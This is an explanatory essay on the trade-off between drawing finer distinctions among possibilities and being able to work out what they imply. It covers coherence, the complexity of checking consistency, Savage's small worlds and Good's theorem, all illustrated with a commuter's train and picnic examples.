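# The trade-off between distinguishing more possibilities and seeing what they imply

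## What a partition is and what coherence demands of it

Anyone who reasons about uncertain matters in limited time faces a trade-off between distinguishing more possibilities and seeing what they imply. A reasoner starts from some list of the ways things might turn out. A short list is easy to manage, but it may combine cases that should be kept separate. A longer list separates them, but the reasoner then has more work to do in seeing which items rule out which others and what each combination implies, and some of that work will go undone in the time available. The problem has no standard name or founding paper. Philosophers, complexity theorists, economists and psychologists have each worked on parts of it, and the basic vocabulary comes from several of these fields.

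### Possibilities and partitions

A commuter on a platform wonders whether the 8:10 train will be late. The simplest description of her morning has two cases, late and on time. Each covers more detailed cases, such as late in the rain and late on a dry day. A *possibility* (economists often say *state*) is one way things might be, described in as much detail as the model uses. A *partition* divides all the possibilities into groups, or *cells*, that do not overlap and leave nothing out. "Late" and "on time" make a partition, but "late" and "raining" do not, because a wet morning with a late train belongs to both and a dry morning with a punctual train belongs to neither.

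If the commuter also asks whether it is raining, her two cells become four. Splitting the cells of a partition into smaller ones is called *refinement*; the result is *finer* and the original is *coarser*. Some partitions are neither finer nor coarser than each other, such as wet/dry and late/on time, since she can be late or on time in either weather. The four-cell partition refines both.

Game theorists use partitions slightly differently, to represent what an agent knows. In their standard model, which Hammond (1996), in *How Restrictive Are Information Partitions*, traces to von Neumann and Morgenstern, a cell contains the states that an agent cannot tell apart given her present information, and learning replaces her partition with a finer one. A commuter in a windowless waiting room cannot tell whether it is wet or dry outside, so the wet and dry states share a cell, even though she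 has the difference in mind. The trade-off concerns the distinctions she draws in thought, whether or not she can find out which cell is the actual one.

### Credences and coherence

A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the commuter's credence that the train will be late is 0.3. Her credences are *coherent* if they agree with the laws of probability. For a finite number of possibilities, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives three rules: no credence is negative, the credences in the separate possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in any proposition equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. The third rule, *additivity*, matters most here. Say her four credences are these:

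| | Raining | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| On time | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Once she has filled in the four inner cells, she has no further choice about the totals.

The best-known argument for the rules, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that breaking them can lead someone to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Someone might have credence 0.75 that the train will be late and 0.30 that it will not, although the two should sum to 1. If she is willing to pay in proportion to her credences, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the train is late and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is not. She then spends $105 and collects $100 whether or not the train is late. One objection is that a person who hates betting might be very confident and still refuse the tickets, so the bets people accept do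 not always match their credences.

Another argument for coherence is based on accuracy instead of bets. A credence's score is the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. The pair 0.75 and 0.30 totals 0.1525 if the train is late and 1.0525 if it is not. The coherent pair 0.725 and 0.275 totals about 0.1513 and 1.0513. The coherent pair scores better in both cases, so the incoherent pair was certain to be further from the truth than necessary.

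### How fast the numbers grow

Each further yes/no question doubles the number of cells, provided the questions are logically independent, meaning that every combination of answers is possible. Rain may still make delays more likely. With *n* such questions there are 2^*n* cells. The commuter has to set only 2^*n* − 1 credences, because they must sum to 1, which fixes the last one. A *proposition* is a claim that is true or false in each cell, so it can be treated as the set of cells where it is true. Each cell is either in that set or out of it, so there are 2^(2^*n*) propositions.

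| Yes/no questions | Cells | Credences to set | Propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 4,294,967,296 |

The four propositions in the first row are "late", "on time", "late or on time", which is true in every cell, and "both late and on time", which is true in none. Once the commuter also asks about rain, school holidays, engineering work and how full the train is, there are about 4.3 billion propositions.

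Two yes-or-no questions give fewer than four cells if they are not independent. "Is it late?" and "Is it more than ten minutes late?" give three, because a train that is more than ten minutes late is also late. Ruling out the fourth combination takes a trivial inference, but a reasoner who missed a harder one would keep giving credence to a case that cannot occur.

### Why an ideal reasoner can refine for free

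This growth doesn't matter for a reasoner with unlimited powers. Because credences are additive, she can split a cell without changing any of her earlier credences. Her credence in "late" was 0.30 before she considered the weather, and it is 0.15 + 0.15 afterwards. Any coherent credences on a coarse partition extend to a finer one, since she can divide each cell's credence among its parts in whatever proportions she thinks right. If the weather turns out to have no bearing on trains, the wasted effort doesn't matter, because she has no limit on how much she can do.

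She may also gain from having four cells. Suppose she hears rain on the roof. She can apply the standard Bayesian rule for new evidence, setting her credences in the dry cells to zero and scaling up the others until they sum to 1. She multiplies them by four, so 0.15 and 0.10 become 0.60 and 0.40, and her credence that the train will be late doubles. With only the cells "late" and "on time", she could not have updated this way, because she could not have formed the proposition "it is raining" from them.

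She is ideal because she never misses a logical relation. A logical truth holds in every cell, so she gives it credence 1, however long its proof would be. *Logical omniscience* is certainty of every logical truth and belief in everything that follows from one's beliefs. Halpern and Pucella (2007) point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that this assumption is wrong for many purposes. For example, designers of secure systems want to reason about attackers who cannot factor a large number, even though the factors follow from the number itself. Like the commuter, such an attacker is a *bounded agent*, a reasoner with limited time, memory or computing power.

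One reply from defenders of the rules is that coherence describes an ideal, in the sense in which there ought to be no war, and does not tell anyone what to do right now. De Finetti offered a more practical reply, a weaker rule that lets a person have no credence at all in many propositions, as long as the credences she does have could be extended to a full coherent set. The commuter then doesn't need 256 opinions about a train. But I doubt the rule saves her much of the checking, because to find out whether her few opinions can be extended this way, she still has to work out how they bear on one another, and that can be very hard even for a modest number of beliefs.

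### A distinction not made and an inference not drawn

There are two quite different ways in which the commuter can fall short of the ideal, apart from simply lacking evidence.

Suppose she knows that the 8:10 never leaves before the 7:55 from the coast has come in, and she has read on the board that the 7:55 will arrive at 8:15. It follows that the 8:10 will leave late, but she has not put the two facts together, and her credence in "late" is still 0.3. She has every distinction she needs but has failed to draw an inference. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about something that logic or mathematics already settles, given what one knows. When she puts the facts together, her credence jumps. This is *logical learning*, a change of credence that comes from drawing an inference rather than from new evidence.

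Suppose instead that the railway runs a special timetable in the weeks when leaves fall on the track, and that she has never conceived of such a thing. She has no view on it, not even that it is unlikely. This is *unawareness*, which Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, describes as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. If a neighbour on the platform mentions the leaf timetable, she undergoes *awareness growth*, which means that she comes to conceive of a new possibility. She could have prepared by including a *catch-all*, a cell for "something else" that stands for every possibility not listed. A catch-all keeps the list complete, but it does not help her decide what the unlisted possibilities would imply.

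More thinking can repair a missed inference but cannot, by itself, supply a missing concept. Elliott (2018) makes this point in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* with an agent called Iggy and a model with four possibilities, one for each combination of truth values for two propositions. Iggy believes the first proposition but lacks a concept he would need to entertain the second. "The first or the second is true" follows from what he believes, so a standard model counts it among his beliefs, even though he cannot form the thought. Elliott argues that Iggy could not reach it even with perfect logic, unlimited memory and endless time, because reasoning only rearranges distinctions he already has.

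The line is less sharp in ordinary life. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern 1985) gave an early logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. Elliott finds that the 1988 version of the work used "awareness" for four things: being able to entertain a possibility, attending to it, having taken it into account, and being able to derive it in a given time. A commuter who knows about school holidays but has not thought of them this morning is an intermediate case. Her partition does not distinguish holidays from school days, but a little reflection might lead her to add the distinction. Another commuter might have thought of it and left it out to keep the problem small.

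An observer who sees only what an agent knows may be unable to tell the two kinds of ignorance apart. Halpern and Pucella review a result showing that, under fairly permissive assumptions, a model of awareness and a model of an agent who computes what she knows can produce exactly the same list of known sentences. An agent limited by computation could lengthen the list with more time, whereas an agent limited by awareness would need a new idea.

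### The trade-off on a fixed budget

The trade-off is a claim about a reasoner with a fixed amount of time or computation. Its weak form is that the finer her partition, the smaller the share of its logical relations she can work out. Suppose the commuter can check a thousand propositions before the train comes. With three questions she can check all 256 propositions, but with five she can check only about one in 4.3 million.

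The strong form is that beyond some point, adding distinctions makes her judgments worse, because she loses more by missing relations than she gains from the new distinctions. This does not follow from the weak form. Most of those 4.3 billion propositions interest no one, and 31 credences determine her credences in all of them. She can find her credence in any one by adding at most 32 numbers. The problem becomes serious when there are too many cells to list (thirty questions give more than a billion) or when she starts with scattered opinions about complicated propositions and has to work out whether they are coherent. She can also reduce the work by assuming that the answers are independent, in which case five credences are enough for all 32 cells. But under that assumption, learning whether it rains would not change her credence about lateness, so the rain question would not help her judge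 it.

The most similar named trade-off comes from artificial intelligence. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, argued that the more a language can express, the harder it can be to work out what follows from sentences written in it. They imagined a robot that must know whether it is raining and where its umbrella is before it can act, but gets stuck on a hard deduction. They granted that their results concern the worst case and that a program may do well on a wide range of questions, but nobody could say what an average case looked like.

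Their trade-off differs somewhat from the commuter's. In the formalisms they compared, expressive power was often the ability to leave facts unspecified. A table that records every train as late or punctual is easy to consult, however detailed it is. "Either the 8:10 or the 8:25 was late" gives less information and is harder to combine with other facts. So the difficulty in reasoning comes from having many detailed cases open at once, not from detail alone. Anyone who refines a partition without knowing which cell is the actual one faces this difficulty.

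Refinement may also hurt, largely apart from the amount of work involved, because it can make coherence require certainty about something a person has not yet worked out. Suppose a commuter knows that a monthly ticket costs £187 and an annual one £2,236, but has not compared them. If she treats "the annual ticket is cheaper" as a yes/no question, a credence of 0.6 is coherent. If she describes the possibilities by the prices and what they add up to, the annual ticket is £8 cheaper in every possibility that fits what she knows, so coherence requires a credence of 1 even before she has done the multiplication. Similarly, a physicist can coherently be unsure whether a new theory implies an old observation only while the description of the possibilities leaves out the mathematics that connects them.

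The two problems have different remedies. When there are too many relations to compute, a faster computer or a longer wait for the train will help. More time would also get the commuter to the right answer about the tickets, but until she finds it, she can't be coherently unsure while using the finer description. To be unsure without violating her standard, she needs either the coarser description or a standard looser than coherence.

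## Checking 138 beliefs for consistency

With five yes/no questions, the commuter could still work through every cell. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated that about the fastest computer physics might allow could not do the same for 138 independent propositions, even if it had been running since the big bang.

### The arithmetic

The computer tests whether a set of beliefs is consistent, meaning that they could all be true together. It searches a truth table, which has one line for each combination of truth values, for a line on which every belief is true. Each line is a cell of a partition, and the number of lines doubles with each independent proposition. A table for 138 propositions has 2^138 lines, or about 3.5 × 10^41.

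Cherniak assumed the machine could check one line in the time light takes to cross a proton. He took a proton to be 10^-13 centimetres wide. Light travels about 3 × 10^10 centimetres per second, so each line takes about 3.3 × 10^-24 seconds and the machine checks 3 × 10^23 lines per second. (The article seems to print the time per line as 2.9 × 10^-23 seconds, but its total uses roughly the right rate.) He took the universe to be 20 billion years old, or 6.3 × 10^17 seconds. In that time the machine would check 1.9 × 10^41 lines, a little over half of the table. With 137 propositions, it would have finished with more than a billion years left.

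The exact inputs hardly matter. Astronomers now put the age of the universe at about 13.8 billion years, which lowers the limit from 137 propositions to 136. A machine a million times faster would manage only 20 more. Slower reasoners do better than one might expect, for the same reason:

| Lines per second | Time available | Most propositions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an hour | 11 |
| 1 million | a year | 44 |
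| 1 billion | a year | 54 |
| 3 × 10^23 | 20 billion years | 137 |

Cherniak was arguing against a principle of "charity" in interpreting other people, associated with the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. On this principle, an interpreter must treat a person's beliefs as perfectly consistent, apart from confusions the person could correct. But a person has far more than 138 things in mind. Cherniak's rough estimate was three million items, of which two million were memories. (He supposed that people learn something new every minute for 70 years, then took off a third for sleep and nine-tenths of the rest for forgetting.)

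Truth tables always give an answer eventually, but predicate logic, which adds "all" and "some", is harder. Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can always determine whether one sentence in predicate logic follows from others. Cherniak was surprised to find no earlier discussion of whether an ideal reasoner would have to do even this.

The example proves less than it may seem to. If someone's beliefs are just the 138 independent propositions, they are obviously consistent, because all of them are true on one line of the truth table. Consistency becomes hard to check when some beliefs are compound, such as "if the signals have failed and there is no relief driver, the train will be late". Checking every line is also about the crudest method possible. Cherniak showed that this method fails, but a better one might succeed.

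### Listed cells and described cells

A reasoner who could list all the cells could easily check what her beliefs entail. They entail a conclusion if it is true in every cell where all the beliefs are true. Course notes from the University of Miami describe this check, done on the rows of a truth table, as a simple decision procedure. It takes no ingenuity, but the work is proportional to the length of the list, which may have 3.5 × 10^41 entries.

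People don't store their beliefs as a list of cells. Five hundred beliefs of a dozen words each would fit on about a dozen pages, and they could describe a set of cells that nobody could write out. But a reasoner who stores sentences instead can't see at a glance what her beliefs imply. She has to work out which cells the sentences jointly allow, and a conclusion may depend on twenty sentences at once. The trade-off Levesque and Brachman described, between what a language can express and how easily one can reason in it, has the same source.

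No step of this reasoning has to be hard. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, observe that a rational agent should be able to make simple inferences, and that almost any complex inference is a series of simple ones. An agent who can take every step therefore seems able to reach every conclusion. They argue that the only way to avoid this result is to count the steps.

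*Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) defines levels of belief by how deeply an agent may nest case splits, where a case split means supposing first that something is true and then that it is false. Say the commuter believes that either the signals have failed or the driver is missing, and that if either has happened the train will be late. At level 0 she does not conclude that the train will be late, because she can combine a belief only with a definite fact, such as "the signals have failed". At level 1 she can reach that conclusion with one split. If the signals have failed, the train is late; if they have not, the driver must be missing, and the train is still late. Each further level allows one more split inside the others, and with 138 nested splits she would be checking the whole truth table again.

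### How hard the described version is

Complexity theorists, who study how the work grows as a problem gets larger, call the consistency question *satisfiability*. The problem is to determine whether a sentence built from propositions with "and", "or" and "not" is true on at least one line of its truth table. Anyone given such a line can check it quickly, even with 138 propositions, but finding one can take much longer.

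*NP* is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that someone can check quickly. *P* is the class that an algorithm can answer quickly without a certificate. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Satisfiability is *NP-complete*, meaning that it belongs to NP and a quick algorithm for it would yield a quick one for every other question in NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by a complexity theorist, gives another example: finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. It is easy to check the 44,850 friendships in a given group, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

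A set of beliefs entails a conclusion exactly when the beliefs and the conclusion's denial cannot all be true together. A single line of a truth table can therefore show that an entailment fails, but showing that it holds may require a long proof. Artemov and Kuznets note that deriving a sentence from known ones is *co-NP-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Modeling a less than ideal agent does not remove the difficulty for the person using the model. Halpern and Pucella found that in several logics designed for agents who miss consequences, deciding whether a sentence is valid is still co-NP-complete.

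Credences can also be checked for consistency. Suppose the commuter has credence 0.6 that it is raining, 0.7 that it is either dry or the train is late, and 0.2 that the train is late. The second credence leaves 0.3 for "raining and on time", so "raining and late" must have the other 0.3 of her credence in rain, and her credence of 0.2 in "late" is too low. *Probabilistic satisfiability* asks whether some assignment of credences to the cells would produce the numbers a person has. De Finetti's weaker rule calls for this check, and Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP, despite the number of cells, because any *m* coherent credences can be reproduced by giving nonzero credence to at most *m* + 1 cells. Those cells are hard to find, but once found they serve as the certificate that the credences are coherent.

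A reasoner can avoid the consistency check by recording her credences in a *Bayesian network*, which is coherent whatever probabilities she enters. The network is a diagram with arrows from each proposition to those that depend directly on it, plus a table for each proposition giving its credence under every combination of truth values of the propositions it depends on. If none of the 138 propositions depends directly on more than three others, she needs at most 138 × 8 = 1,104 numbers. She must still calculate her credence in any particular proposition from these tables.

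Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this task is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. For any sentence, we can build a network in which each basic proposition has credence 0.5 and further propositions compute, piece by piece, whether the sentence is true. The credence in the last proposition is the share of truth-table lines on which the sentence is true. This share is above zero exactly when the sentence is satisfiable, so finding the credence also settles satisfiability. Multiplying the credence by the total number of lines gives the number that make the sentence true. Dan Roth proved in 1996 that exact inference is *#P-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems of counting certificates.

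Without evidence, the commuter can easily get a rough answer. She can generate 10,000 imaginary mornings from her tables and count the late trains, which will usually bring her within 0.01 of the right credence. But once she has evidence, she can use only the mornings that match it, and if she has observed something rare, there may be hardly any. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximation is NP-hard in general. Unless P equals NP, no quick deterministic method can guarantee an answer within any fixed margin smaller than 0.5. Even that guarantee would be very modest, because someone who ignores the network and always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5.

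All these results would lose their force if P turned out to equal NP. Most theorists think it does not, but the question was still open in December 2026. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that solving some problems takes something close to trying every possible answer. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the proof-checking program Lean confirmed a time bound slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper but still enough to refute the hypothesis. OpenAI's algorithm can also count the solutions of a standard form of satisfiability, though its running time still grows faster than any fixed power. The gains are very remote in practice. According to Voss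 (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's algorithm overtakes brute force at 10^10000 variables.

In November, however, both companies proved that no circuit of moderate size, built only from additions and multiplications, can compute the *permanent*, a particular sum of products of the numbers in a square table. No regrouping of the terms makes this sum short. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls the result a central algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P and NP differ. The proof covers only the permanent, but it has some bearing on credences, since a credence in a Bayesian network is also a sum of products, often with a vast number of terms.

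### When structure keeps a fine partition manageable

Working with 138 propositions can still be easy if they form a chain in which each depends directly only on the one before. For example, whether the 8:10 is late might depend on the 7:55, which depends on the 7:40, and so on. The commuter then needs one credence for the first train and two for each of the others, 275 in all. To find her credence that the last train is late, she works along the chain with two multiplications per link, 274 in all. She never has to go through the 3.5 × 10^41 cells of her partition.

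The same method works, with more effort, for any network in which no two propositions are connected by more than one path, as long as each has only a few direct influences. When there are several paths, the work depends mainly on the largest number of propositions she has to consider at once. A large network can therefore be easy to check if it is sparse, while a smaller one may be infeasible if every proposition is connected to every other.

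Beliefs without credences can have helpful structure too. If 138 propositions fall into 23 groups of six and no belief mentions propositions from more than one group, the reasoner can check each group separately. That takes 23 tables of 64 lines, or 1,472 lines in total. Cherniak thought that keeping beliefs in compartments also makes a mistake in one less likely to spread to the others. But he thought there are limits to how far anyone could divide a mind this way, because beliefs about one subject so often bear on another.

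So the number of cells alone is a poor measure of difficulty. But the structure has to exist, and the reasoner has to be right about it. If she treats two groups as independent when a common cause links them, her calculations will be easy and her credences coherent, but those credences may still be badly wrong.

### Adding words without adding cells

New vocabulary can also make reasoning easier. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes and every pigeon is in a hole, some hole has at least two pigeons. With twelve pigeons and eleven holes, there are 132 propositions such as "pigeon 3 is in hole 7", one for each pairing, which is nearly Cherniak's 138. A child can see by counting that the beliefs "every pigeon is in some hole" and "no two pigeons share a hole" are inconsistent, but a truth table would need about 5 × 10^39 lines to show it.

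*Resolution* is a simple proof method widely used in automated reasoning. It derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C", and repeats this kind of step until it reaches a contradiction. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof for the pigeonhole problem grows exponentially with the number of holes, so choosing the steps more cleverly cannot avoid this growth.

*Extended resolution* adds only permission to introduce a new letter as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that this is enough for a pigeonhole proof of polynomial size. Each step of the proof removes the last pigeon and the last hole, and if another pigeon was in that hole, that pigeon moves to the place the removed one left. The new letters describe the resulting arrangement. For example, one letter stands for "pigeon 3 is now in hole 7", which means that pigeon 3 was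 already there, or that it was in the last hole and the removed pigeon was in hole 7. If twelve pigeons could fit into eleven holes without sharing, then eleven could fit into ten, and eventually two could fit into one without sharing, which is impossible.

Cook's new letters do not refine the partition. The definitions determine where each pigeon is "now" from where all the pigeons were, so no cell splits. Similarly, the commuter adds no new possibility when she defines "disrupted" as "late or cancelled". Cook's letters make the proof much shorter, so a richer vocabulary does not always make the logic harder to work through.

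Somebody still has to think of the definition. Artemov and Kuznets make a similar point about an earlier logic by Ho Ngoc Duc, which counted how many steps an agent needs to learn something. An agent can know a thing after *n* steps only if she takes the right ones, and she may follow a bad strategy and end up with nothing. A good definition probably doesn't always exist, because if every entailment in propositional logic had a short proof by extended resolution, NP and co-NP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

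### From the worst case to a particular agent

NP-completeness is a property of an infinite family of questions, and a particular agent only ever faces some of them. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a very large one that was solved. Deciding whether a round trip exists within a given length is NP-complete. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June researchers had proved that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, and in May 2004 they proved that none was shorter at all. The computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one machine. Someone who had to travel in June 2003 could have used Helsgaun's route without waiting for the full proof, knowing it was at most 69 units longer than the shortest.

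The theorems therefore do not imply that a given person will fail to see what her beliefs entail. She may also fail even with an algorithm that theorists call fast, because a fixed power of the length of a question can still be more steps than she has time for. The theorems do limit what anyone can reasonably demand of all agents. Unless P equals NP, no method is both quick and correct for every set of beliefs, so no feasible procedure can guarantee that every bounded agent will be coherent, whatever she believes.

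A more modest rule might require her to get most of the cases she meets right. Cherniak knew that hard cases can be rare, and he cited the mathematician Stephen Smale's proof that they are, in a sense, for a common method of optimization. He suggested judging a program by its performance on a representative sample of problems. But drawing the sample requires deciding which problems matter and how often they come up, and he thought this depends on people's goals and needs, which are hard to define precisely.

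## Planning a picnic and choosing how many possibilities to consider

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave Bayesian decision theory its standard form. An agent lists the states of the world and the acts open to her. She gives each state a credence and each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much she values it. She then picks the act with the highest *expected utility*, the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by her credences. But Savage wrote that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" on the principle behind the theory, in a sentence his son quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020).

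Savage summed up the principle with the proverb "look before you leap". A person who followed it to the extreme would choose a single policy now for the rest of her life, covering every state that might arise. The opposing proverb is "you can cross that bridge when you come to it".

Suppose the commuter can hold a picnic in the park, on the beach or in her garden. She will decide on the morning, when she knows the answers to some yes/no questions about the weather, the trains and the guests. A policy assigns a place to each combination of answers. With three questions there are 8 combinations and 3^8 = 6,561 policies. With ten there are 1,024 combinations, and the number of policies has 489 digits. She can find the best policy without listing them all by choosing the best place for each combination, which takes 3,072 valuations, three per combination. But each valuation is also hard, because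 how good an afternoon on the beach would be depends on what comes of it later, and the principle applies to working that out too.

Savage thought the task impossible even with the states and acts reduced as far as was reasonable. In his view, people handle decisions one at a time by confining their attention to a *small world*, a problem simple enough to think through before acting. The *grand world* is the description that includes every detail that matters to the person. Savage could not give criteria for choosing a small world, and he suspected the choice would always depend on judgment and experience.

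### When a small world gives the right answer

A small world is a coarse partition of the grand world. Say the commuter divides Saturday into "wet", with credence 0.25, and "dry", with credence 0.75. She values a picnic at 10 on a dry day and −10 on a wet one, and a museum trip at 2 in any weather. The picnic's expected utility is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5, so she prefers it to the museum.

The 10 has to stand for many different dry days. Suppose "dry" covers calm days, with credence 0.5, when a picnic is worth 14, and windy days, with credence 0.25, when it is worth 2. Then 10 is exactly right, because it is the average of 14 and 2 weighted by her credences. The coarse calculation always agrees with the fine one if the utility of each act *a* in each cell *B* is an average of this kind over the possibilities *s* in the cell:

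u(a, B) = Σ p(s | B) × u(a, s)

However, people use small worlds to avoid working out such averages. If the commuter pictures only calm days, she will write 14 instead of 10 and value the picnic at 8. She will still be right to prefer it to the museum, but she will also wrongly prefer it to a concert worth 6.

Savage wanted the credences that a person's small-world choices reveal to match their grand-world credences. In his theory, an outcome has the same utility whichever state it occurs in. One of his examples is a man deciding whether to spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible. "Owning the convertible" is an outcome in the man's small world, but in the grand world it is a gamble on, among other things, what holidays he will be able to take. Savage's own condition is that each such gamble is worth the same on average in every cell. If it holds, the two sets of credences match.

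When this fails, a person's choices can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still imply the wrong credences. Suppose Saturday is equally likely to be wet or dry, and the prize for a correct bet on it is a ticket to an outdoor concert on Sunday. Good weather tends to last, so the ticket is worth 8 on average after a dry Saturday and 4 after a wet one. The commuter will then bet as though her credence in a dry Saturday were 8/(8 + 4), or two-thirds, when it is one-half. Savage called such a small world a *pseudo-microcosm*, as opposed to a *microcosm*, in which the credences implied by her choices match her actual ones.

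James Joyce restated the requirement in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). An agent can rationally rely on a small-world decision only if she is committed to thinking that she would decide the same way after refining it to the grand world. Her coarse valuations are then estimates of the finer ones. This works only if the value of an act doesn't depend on how finely she divides the states. Joyce objected that David Lewis's causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they would bring about, does not apply to the small-world decisions people actually face. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) proposes a variant of Lewis's theory meant to fix this. Joyce's requirement seems right as a standard, but the commuter can't check that she meets it without doing the refinement she wanted to avoid.

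Small worlds can also affect one another. According to *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, Savage's axioms do not justify maximizing expected utility within each small world unless the gambles in different small worlds are probabilistically independent. For example, a fair bet on rain has no value on its own, but someone who has put her savings into an outdoor wedding might want it because it pays out when she most needs the money.

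### What makes a world large

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) argues that Bayesian theory is the right theory only in small worlds, and that economists have ignored Savage's warning by applying it everywhere. An agent can satisfy Savage's axioms, which require her decisions to be consistent with each other, even if her credences are inaccurate. Consistency is also sometimes worth giving up. Physicists, for example, keep both quantum theory and relativity, which conflict where they overlap, because each predicts well in its own domain.

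Binmore thinks consistency is useful in a small world as a test of gut feelings. The agent asks herself what she would believe after each possible course of events. Her answers probably won't fit together, so she adjusts them until they do. Bayes's rule is then just bookkeeping that saves her from remembering all the answers. In a large world, she can't go through every course of events in advance. If events take a course she never examined, she may have good reason to think again instead of updating mechanically.

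Savage's sentence about the picnic also mentions chess, which is a strange example of a large world. Binmore says that a game is a small world almost by definition, and Huttegger (2017), in *Large Worlds*, calls a world small when its structure is fully known, as it is in chess, where the rules settle every possible position. But chess is not small by the test Binmore used in an earlier paper, *Making decisions in large worlds*, which is closer to Savage's and calls a world small if it is always feasible to look before leaping.

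People call a world "large" either because it has too many known possibilities to work through, as chess does, or because they are unaware of one that matters. Savage's complaint was mainly that considering every possibility when planning a picnic would take too much work. Binmore's example of unawareness is Isaac Newton, whom nobody blames for not considering that velocities near the speed of light don't simply add. Binmore's case against universal Bayesianism draws on both problems, but it is stronger for unawareness, which more thinking alone can't fix.

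### Free evidence and Good's theorem

The commuter can choose how much to find out about Saturday as well as how finely to describe it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility. Ramsey (1990) had proved this earlier in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published sixty years after his death, and Janina Hosiasson published the central result in 1931.

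The evidence is a partition with cells E₁, E₂ and so on, and the agent will learn which cell is the actual one. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of act *a* now and EU(a | Eᵢ) for its expected utility once she has learned Eᵢ. Let a* be the act that looks best now. The proof has three steps:

1. By additivity, EU(a*) is the average of EU(a* | Eᵢ) over the cells, weighted by her credence in each.
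2. If she looks first, then in each cell she will choose the act that is best there. That act is at least as good as a*, because a* is still available.
3. An average of numbers that are at least as large is at least as large, so Σ p(Eᵢ) × maxₐ EU(a | Eᵢ) ≥ EU(a*).

She gains something if at least one answer she thinks possible would make a different act better than the one she would otherwise choose. With a perfect forecast, the commuter will have a picnic if it is dry and go to the museum if it is wet, so she expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. Without the forecast she expects 5, so the forecast is worth up to 3 to her. The argument also applies to a more detailed forecast, which is more free evidence once she has learned from a rough forecast which cell she is in.

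*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines the proof's assumptions. One is that learning the answer doesn't change how good the outcomes are. This fails for someone who reads the last page of a detective novel first, because the evidence is free but makes the book less enjoyable. The proof also assumes precise credences. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't extend to agents whose credence in rain is a range, such as 0.2 to 0.6, at least on the existing decision theories that its authors find plausible.

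For a bounded agent, though, the theorem's biggest assumption is that evidence takes no effort to obtain or interpret. A forecast worth 3 units isn't worth reading if interpreting it takes effort worth 4. Ian Hacking argued in the same year as Good that the effort of thinking counts too. A defender of the theorem can reply that such cases aren't exceptions, because once we include the effort, the agent faces an ordinary Bayesian trade-off between a better choice and the work of reaching it. That seems right for effort she can estimate, but it doesn't help with mistakes she doesn't know she is making.

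### How information can hurt

*Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, first circulated in 1989) studies agents who make such mistakes. They take signals at face value and fail to notice when nothing happens. A shopper can quickly add up the prices in a basket without working out what weather around the world explains them, which would take much longer, but an ideal Bayesian has to do both.

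One of his examples has three states, which could be three kinds of Saturday. Two radio stations forecast the weather, one for the morning and one for the afternoon. Each broadcasts only when it expects its half of the day to be dry, and both are always right. The commuter believes what she hears but never wonders why a station is silent.

| Saturday | Credence | What she hears | What she thinks possible | Value of a picnic |
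|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rain | 2/7 | "Dry afternoon" | Morning rain or dry all day | −1 |
| Dry all day | 3/7 | Both bulletins | Dry all day | 1 |
| Afternoon rain | 2/7 | "Dry morning" | Afternoon rain or dry all day | −1 |

Whenever she hears just one bulletin, her credence that the day will be dry rises to 3/5, so she goes on the picnic, although a more careful listener would have inferred from the other station's silence that it was going to rain. She also goes when she hears both bulletins, so she goes every time, and her expected utility is 3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7. With no radio, she would have seen that the odds were against a dry day, stayed at home and got 0.

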